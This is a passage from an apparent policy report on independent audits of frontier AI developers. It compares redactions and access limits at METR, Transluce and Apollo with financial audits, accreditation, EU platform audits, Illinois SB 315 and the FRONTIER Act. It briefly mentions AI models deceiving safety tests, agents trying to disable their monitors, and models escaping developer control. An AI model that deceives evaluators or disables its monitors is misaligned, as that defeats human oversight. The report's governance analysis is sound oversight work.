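In the autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR could freely state its broad conclusions about risk. Anthropic therefore kept the narrow promise about key findings, although it redacted heavily. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learned that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further, but not why it thought so. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. If so, the redactions made it harder for METR to answer sceptics, even though Anthropic had not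 changed the conclusion.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. Transluce will study at least one such model, but it will publish results only about released ones. Suppose OpenAI's tests detect deception in every released model but miss it in the unreleased one. Transluce could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it couldn't publish the result. It is allowed to say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but a public conclusion limited to released models might not be affected.

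OpenAI has a fair reason to hide what an unreleased model can do, but much less reason to hide whether its safety tests worked on that model. The public can eventually test released models, so the bar on publishing results from unreleased ones withholds the results that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Transluce should be able to publish those results when OpenAI releases the model, or after six months if OpenAI keeps it private.

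### Reporting limits and refusals

Apollo Research calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency". It will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

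These rights discourage a developer from refusing, because readers may suspect that the missing evidence was unfavourable. They can also help while the access can still be changed, as Apollo's public complaint in December showed.

For each request, an auditor should publish what it hoped to learn and, if the developer refused, the reason given and the conclusion the auditor could not reach as a result. A count of refusals doesn't show how much they matter. If OpenAI granted 18 of Transluce's 20 requests, the other two might concern a trivial log or the records on which the whole assessment depended. The auditor should also give the dates of each request and reply, because permission that arrives in the fifth week of a six-week visit may be little better than a refusal.

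METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss in its assessment of Anthropic. Other evaluators should do the same, though such a table can be incomplete. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed, and evaluators cannot list records they never knew existed.

### What happened when laws required disclosure

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American audit regulator, publishes a report after it inspects an audit firm. The report describes, without naming clients, audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors found such failures in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They choose many of the riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, these failures are not rare, even after two decades of inspection reports.

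The PCAOB must keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In October 2011 the board decided that Deloitte had not done enough and published criticisms it had first sent the firm in 2008. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems, but clients may wait years to learn about them.

The omissions also seem to make the reports less useful. Lennox and Pittman, in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), found that companies did not appear to use PCAOB reports when they chose audit firms. Companies had responded to the earlier peer reviews, which gave an overall opinion and disclosed weaknesses in a firm's controls. An AI audit report that described a few failed tests but omitted the auditor's opinion of the whole safety programme might be just as easy to ignore.

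Companies can easily avoid publishing anything under New York City's law on hiring algorithms. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary on their websites comparing how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.75. The law doesn't require an employer with a poor ratio to stop using the tool.

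In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for these disclosures at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, doesn't use such a tool, or thinks its tool is exempt.

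The city has done little to check whether companies comply. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department mainly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because a rejected candidate may not know that an employer used a tool.

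An AI audit law could avoid this problem by listing the developers it covers. Each would have to post its audit report by a fixed date or sign a statement explaining why it didn't have to. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a regulator could check every entry in a day.

### Secrets, boilerplate and candour

Protecting trade secrets is the strongest argument for redactions in a report like METR's. Anthropic lists information about computing power and training among the things it can't share publicly. If METR had published exactly how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, competitors could have copied the methods and sped up their own research, worsening the problem METR was studying.

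The fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival doesn't justify giving the developer control over conclusions. Evaluators can address that fear directly, mainly by limiting who learns what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved in a project know which developer they are working with, and they discuss it by codename.

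Trade secrets also lose value quickly when developers release new models every few months, so redactions that protect them should expire after a year unless the developer shows they are still needed. Security redactions are different because the developer can often fix the weakness they hide. If Anthropic closed a gap in its monitoring, for instance, a description of the gap would then be much less useful to an attacker and might help other developers find the same mistake.

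Publication can also encourage stock phrases that fit any client. This is hard to avoid. Ithaka S+R found that 79% of the WSCUC letters cited at least one standard on planning and continuous improvement, and 77% cited academic quality. Colleges may really share these weaknesses, but criticism that applies to most of them doesn't help a student choose. An AI auditor can avoid the problem by reporting a specific result, such as "the monitor missed 14 of 200 attempts to disable it", along with the number of misses that would have been acceptable.

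The loss of candour is harder to measure. A reviewer may soften a report that a college's applicants will read, and a developer's employees may tell an evaluator less if they expect the news to quote them. PulseAugur's summary of a preliminary METR paper reports METR's concern that disclosure could discourage developers from looking for risks. Compulsory testing would limit that danger, because a developer couldn't avoid bad findings by choosing not to test.

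Publication hasn't stopped reviewers from making criticisms. WSCUC has posted its letters for more than a decade and still names faults in almost all of them, although readers can't tell what it left out. METR was also free to publish its criticisms of Anthropic's February risk report, including that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

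### Who should see the full report

Full publication would let other researchers check everything and make it hardest for the developer to hide a bad result. It would also expose security flaws and training methods. As long as audits are voluntary, developers would probably respond by giving auditors less access, so the published reports would be complete but based on much shallower investigations.

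A public summary, with an unredacted copy for a regulator, protects secrets better. The regulator could check whether the summary was fair, which matters because an accurate summary can still mislead. For example, Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public claim of an acceleration below a factor of two was accurate by its private estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A law requiring every report to go to a regulator would be simpler.

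The weakness of this arrangement is that the public has to trust the regulator to act. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, and confidentiality rules had kept them from depositors. Publishing them might have started a run on the bank sooner, but keeping them secret meant that nobody outside could ask why the supervisors were waiting. An AI regulator should therefore have to publish the number of serious findings still open at each developer and how long each has been open, even if it can't describe them.

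A neutral party could instead decide which redactions are justified. METR (2025) is a partial precedent. It examined the redactions Anthropic made to its own report on sabotage risk and found them justified on balance and accurately marked, but METR could only give an opinion. METR also wouldn't be neutral in a dispute about one of its own reports, and neither would the OpenAI Foundation committee that hears Transluce's complaints.

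A developer can also avoid this kind of review by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on non-public evidence but had no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, so METR did not judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A neutral reviewer would need to examine such omissions too.

The best arrangement would combine a detailed public report with an unredacted copy for a regulator, and use a neutral reviewer only when the auditor and developer disagree about a redaction. The reviewer could be a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the disputed passages in private, as judges already do with confidential documents. The developer would have to show what harm publishing each passage would cause, and the reviewer would have ten working days to decide. If the reviewer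 upheld a redaction, they would approve a sentence explaining what kind of evidence was missing and whether it made the developer look better or worse. The verdict, scope, fees and list of refused requests would still be published on the original date, so a developer couldn't delay them by disputing something else.

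## Legal independence rules and supervision of auditors

Illinois's SB 315, the only American law that requires AI developers to undergo outside audits, lets the developers redact the auditors' reports themselves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026.

### What Illinois requires

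The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rules to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The company must also hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

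The Act limits the audit to the section on frameworks and transparency, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes it as covering the developer's obligations under the whole Act. An auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported safety incidents to the state within 72 hours or followed the rules on whistleblowers.

A bigger limitation is that the developer writes the framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models, but Illinois sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer that chose a lax threshold and kept to it could pass the audit.

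The developer may pay the auditor, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists. No state body approves auditors, so the developer first judges whether a firm is competent.

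The Act entitles auditors to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under it. Transluce, by contrast, can only ask OpenAI for more access. Under the Act, a developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The Act does not name anyone to settle disputes over what is necessary. If the developer refuses to provide a record, the auditor can describe the gap in its report or decline to sign.

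The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they saw. The lead auditor signs it. These requirements cover much of what outsiders need, though the Act doesn't require the report to give the fee or list refused requests.

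Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

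DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act lets the agency and the attorney general request the report only "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to have one occasionally. The attorney general could probably demand the full report during a lawsuit, but would need grounds to sue first, and the best evidence might be in the part the developer redacted.

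Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can be fined for not hiring an auditor or for breaking its own framework, so an honest adverse report could lead to a fine for the developer. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a fault, so it doesn't add to what an auditor risks by staying silent.

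### Ties the law leaves open

The Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term included the hope of future fees, no paid auditor could qualify, so a court would probably read it as covering shares, loans and similar stakes.

| Tie between auditor and developer | Likely treatment under SB 315 |
|---|---|
| Either one owns shares in the other | Barred |
| The auditor hopes to win next year's audit | Allowed |
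| The auditor also sells the developer consulting or software | Probably allowed |
| A member of the audit team owns shares in the developer | Disclosure; unclear whether the ban applies |
| A member of the team is discussing a job with the developer | Disclosure, if the firm considers it a conflict |
| A nonprofit auditor's donor has invested in the developer | No specific rule |
| The same firm audits the developer for 30 years | Allowed |

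If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, that investment would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not OpenAI. Accenture's ordinary business with Anthropic probably isn't a financial interest, but the two companies' planned joint spending on evaluation might be.

The most serious omission is a rule on replacing auditors. A developer that dislikes one year's report can hire another firm for the next without giving a reason. American listed companies can also replace their auditors, but they must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the departing firm, which must state whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could adopt the same rule without choosing developers' auditors for them.

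### The federal bill and its licensed verifiers

Six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, with the same ban on financial interests. The requirement would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million.

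Developers that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to judge their safety. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the IVO would assess the company continuously and could see unredacted records at any time. If the IVO thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

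Unlike an Illinois auditor, an IVO would have to decide whether the developer's precautions were good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest experts could easily disagree about how to weigh faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. A developer could therefore look for a verifier that was optimistic about the benefits.

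The bill's best idea is its rule for revoking licences. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer then failed to make. This would give IVOs a reason to report faults, since keeping quiet about one could end their business. But the rule works only if somebody discovers the fault, and the worst failures may be too rare to expose a careless verifier before it has done harm.

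To get a licence, an applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". This is hard to do when that industry pays the auditors. A body that did little besides auditing AI developers could not meet a 10% cap like FAR.AI's. The regulations would have to allow this dependence or require another source of funding, and the bill leaves that choice to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The bill's sponsors evidently see the difficulty, because they also want the GAO to report yearly on whether IVOs remain independent.

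Fathom, a group that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers with revocable licences would keep up with the science better than fixed rules. Competition might well improve the verifiers' methods, but it made vehicle inspectors more lenient. New York's garages stayed lenient even though the state revoked some garages' licences.

The bill proposes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, much heavier than those in Illinois. A developer that skipped its audit for a year could owe $365 million. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules, though state attorneys general could choose to receive reports and help enforce the federal rules. In anticipation of a federal law, Illinois lets developers comply by following federal rules that are at least as strict as its own.

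LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

### State pilots, the White House Accord and the European code

Connecticut has gone further than Congress in licensing verifiers, while Virginia has only ordered a study. AI Frontiers reports that a Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a multi-year pilot. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded certified developers from liability for harm.

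A full shield would make a certificate valuable for much the same reason that federal aid made accreditation valuable. If certification saved a developer an expected $50 million in lawsuits, a lenient certifier would be worth a lot of money to it. Connecticut's weaker version is safer because a court can still examine whether the certifier did its job. California and New York already have laws on advanced AI, but according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, they require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

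The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much looser. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

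The signatories may use either an auditor or an evaluator, so a company could argue that a few weeks of testing met its commitment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. The objection is right, although Desai's company sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter entry rules.

The board audit committee is the most useful feature of the American financial audit rules. Since 2002, the audit committees of American listed companies have had to hire, pay and oversee the financial auditor, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't choose who checks them. AI companies could immediately give their safety committees the same job for AI auditors. This arrangement would help most where managers and directors disagree, and least where both want the model released.

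The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should have qualified, independent outsiders test those models. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, though it gives developers an incentive to be too selective. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act duties underlying the code.

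| Scheme | What the outside assessment leads to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A redacted public report | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | A redacted audit report; verifiers refer imminent dangers to the Commerce Secretary | Pending in a House committee |
| Connecticut pilot | Help for the company in court | Enacted |
| California SB 813 | Would have shielded the company from liability | Failed |
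| White House Accord | A report to a board committee | Signed; voluntary |
| EU code of practice | Evidence for the developer's safety report to regulators | In use; voluntary |

Under each of these schemes, the developer would choose its own outside auditor and would usually pay it too.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company follows rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising and risks to the public.

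The DSA's independence rules are stricter than Illinois's. Fees must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. No firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The rule on other services would prohibit some of the consulting that SB 315 appears to allow, although a firm could still hope to sell the platform unrelated work.

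Platforms may remove confidential passages from the public report, but they must then send the Commission the complete version and explain the cuts. An auditor that isn't fully satisfied must recommend changes. The platform has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

The first reports came out in late 2024. The auditors, mostly large accounting and consulting firms, gave several platforms negative overall opinions. Paying the auditor therefore did not guarantee a favorable report, at least under a law that gives a regulator the full report and the power to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

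Researchers who read the reports still had many criticisms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the ones readers cared about most. Many terms in the law are vague, and auditors often tested a platform against its own interpretation of them. They tended to focus more on whether the platform had assessed risks to the public than on whether the assessment was good. The auditors' methods also differed so much that platforms were hard to compare.

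Illinois's auditors will probably have the same problem, because they too will test companies against standards the companies wrote. European officials did not rely on the audits to find violations. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaking the DSA, in a case it had opened two years earlier, before any audit report existed. The Commission can ask auditors for information, but nobody licenses them or routinely inspects their work.

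### How the government approves accreditors

The Department of Education supervises American accreditors and recognises each one for up to five years at a time. The accreditor files a petition, and the Department's staff compare it with federal criteria. The National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI) then questions the accreditor in public and votes on a recommendation. A senior official makes the decision, which the accreditor can appeal to the education secretary and then challenge in court.

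This did little to make accreditors insist on better results, largely because of Congress. In 2006 and 2007, President George W. Bush's Education Secretary, Margaret Spellings, tried to make accreditors set firmer expectations for student achievement. Colleges objected that the government was taking over academic judgements. Congress responded in 2008 by barring the Education Department from regulating accreditors' standards on student achievement, though an accreditor must still have such standards to be recognised.

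The Department could still have examined whether accreditors enforced their own standards, but it mostly reviewed their paperwork. Its inspector general found in 2018 that accreditors could choose which colleges' files to submit as proof that they followed their own rules. The Department was therefore relying on a kind of self-study by accreditors, who themselves relied on self-studies by colleges. A few files chosen at random would have been much better evidence.

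Withdrawing an accreditor's recognition was also too drastic to use often, as the long struggle over ACICS illustrates. The Department can demand improvements or limit an accreditor's scope, but it can't simply fine an accreditor for approving one college that should have failed.

### Recognition and political pressure

In 2008, Congress tried to protect NACIQI from political control. Until then the education secretary had appointed every member. Now the secretary appoints six of the 18, and the House and Senate appoint six each, divided between the parties. But the committee only gives advice, so an administration can reject its recommendations.

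In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on accreditation. It directed the education secretary to take action, including ending recognition, against accreditors that performed poorly or required what the administration considered unlawful discrimination in the name of diversity. The order also called for more attention to student outcomes, which critics of accreditors had wanted for years. The administration relied on accreditors' need for federal recognition to press both demands.

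The Department soon showed how it could use this dependence against a particular university. In June 2025 it told the Middle States Commission on Higher Education that Columbia University no longer appeared to meet the commission's standards, because federal officials had concluded that Columbia had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Within weeks the commission warned Columbia that its accreditation might be in jeopardy. In July the administration sent Harvard's accreditor a similar notice. The government may have had real grounds for concern in both cases, but an accreditor that needs the Department's approval can't easily treat such a notice like any other complaint.

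The Department also postponed NACIQI's summer 2025 meeting until the autumn, when the six seats filled by the secretary were due to become vacant. The final rule of October 2026 then added requirements on intellectual diversity and made it easier for new accreditors to enter. Public university systems in six southern states had already announced their own accreditor. State politicians have considerable influence over the universities that founded it, so it would be under pressure from both its members and their governments, though it may still turn out to be rigorous.

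Recognition was therefore too weak to make accreditors tackle bad results, but Congress left such broad grounds for threatening an accreditor that the government could use recognition to pass on political demands.

### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the PCAOB to supervise the auditors of listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose audits, read the working papers and ask the audit team to justify its conclusions. The PCAOB looks for mistakes in finished audits, whereas the Department of Education mostly checked whether accreditors had suitable procedures.

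The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a compulsory levy on listed companies. An audit firm that dislikes its inspectors can't cut their budget or look for an easier supervisor. The board can also fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies, so it can punish a firm without putting it out of business.

There is some good evidence that auditors are stricter when their work may be inspected. Some foreign governments let the PCAOB inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States, and others did not. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls. The governments didn't decide at random, so the comparison is consistent with an effect of inspection but doesn't prove it.

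Inspectors can also be too close to the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked information to learn which of its audits the board would inspect. Staff then reworked some of the files. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. AI inspectors would face the same risk in a much smaller profession, where the person choosing which test to repeat may once have worked with the person who ran it.

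The PCAOB has limited independence from politicians because the SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and rules. The SEC removed one chairman in 2021 under a Democratic president, and another chair stepped down in July 2025 after the SEC's new Republican leader asked her to leave. The SEC named a new chairman and three other members in January 2026. The House also voted in 2025 to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the final budget law did not include the proposal. The board still inspects audit firms, but the firms now know that a new administration can replace the people in charge of inspections.

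### Licensing, repeat audits and an oversight board

Licensing gives an auditor more to lose. In the earlier worked example, hiding a fault had an expected cost of $1 million and reporting it cost $3 million. Suppose that an auditor caught hiding a fault would lose a licence worth $30 million on top of the original $20 million, and that repeat audits raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%. The expected cost of hiding the fault would then be $10 million, more than the cost of reporting it.

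| Supervision | Expected cost of hiding the fault | Expected cost of reporting it | Self-interested choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% × $20m = $1m | $3m | Hide |
| Licence only | 5% × $50m = $2.5m | $3m | Hide |
| Repeat audits only | 20% × $20m = $4m | $3m | Report |
| Both | 20% × $50m = $10m | $3m | Report |
| Both, but officials favour the developer | 20% × $50m = $10m | $3m + 25% × $30m = $10.5m | Hide |

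In the last case, officials want to protect a particular developer, and reporting a fault adds 25 percentage points to the auditor's risk of losing its licence. The auditor was honest towards its client because it could lose its licence, and for the same reason it now fears the government. The real incentive to hide a fault could be even stronger, because the same officials might ignore a fault that the auditor had hidden.

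Repeat audits are the better first step. They discourage lax auditing without requiring auditors to be licensed, and officials find it harder to misuse them if inspectors pick the tests by lottery and publish every result. Because there are so few large developers, inspectors could recheck part of every audit each year, which the PCAOB could never do for thousands of listed companies. Inspectors would need the developers' unredacted records and stored copies of the tested models, so Illinois would have to give its officials more access than SB 315 does. The state already plans to charge large developers for administering the Act, and legislators could add the cost of rechecks to that charge.

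However, repeat audits can't show that a whole profession has accepted too low a standard. The history of accreditation suggests that a supervisor that can't set the standard will end up checking procedures. An AI regulator should therefore set a few minimum results itself, such as how often a monitor must catch an agent trying to disable it, and revise them each year as models improve.

Minimum results would also make political interference easier to see. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk helps because it covers mass casualties and very large losses, not a chatbot's opinions. An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics would have to invent a danger of that size. The bill offers weaker protection on licences, because one Under Secretary, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, would write the rules, grant the licences and revoke them. Expert panels could advise,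 but NACIQI's experience suggests that advice won't restrain an administration that has already decided what to do.

An audit oversight board could divide these powers. One team would choose the repeat tests at random, and a separate panel would decide on licences, with published reasons and a right of appeal. The board's members could serve staggered terms, and a levy set by formula would protect its budget. But Congress can't make such a board fully independent. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the strongest protections against removing PCAOB members, and Congress can always abolish a body it created.

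Adding a second supervisor may be a better safeguard than designing a single one perfectly. If Illinois and a federal board could both read the full reports and order rechecks, a federal official who wanted to protect a developer couldn't conceal a fault alone. Two supervisors would cost more, and developers would reasonably object to two different standards. The supervisors could share one standard and one annual audit while each kept its own right to inspect. The FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general part of this role, but the Act would be stronger if they could also order a recheck when the federal government declined to.
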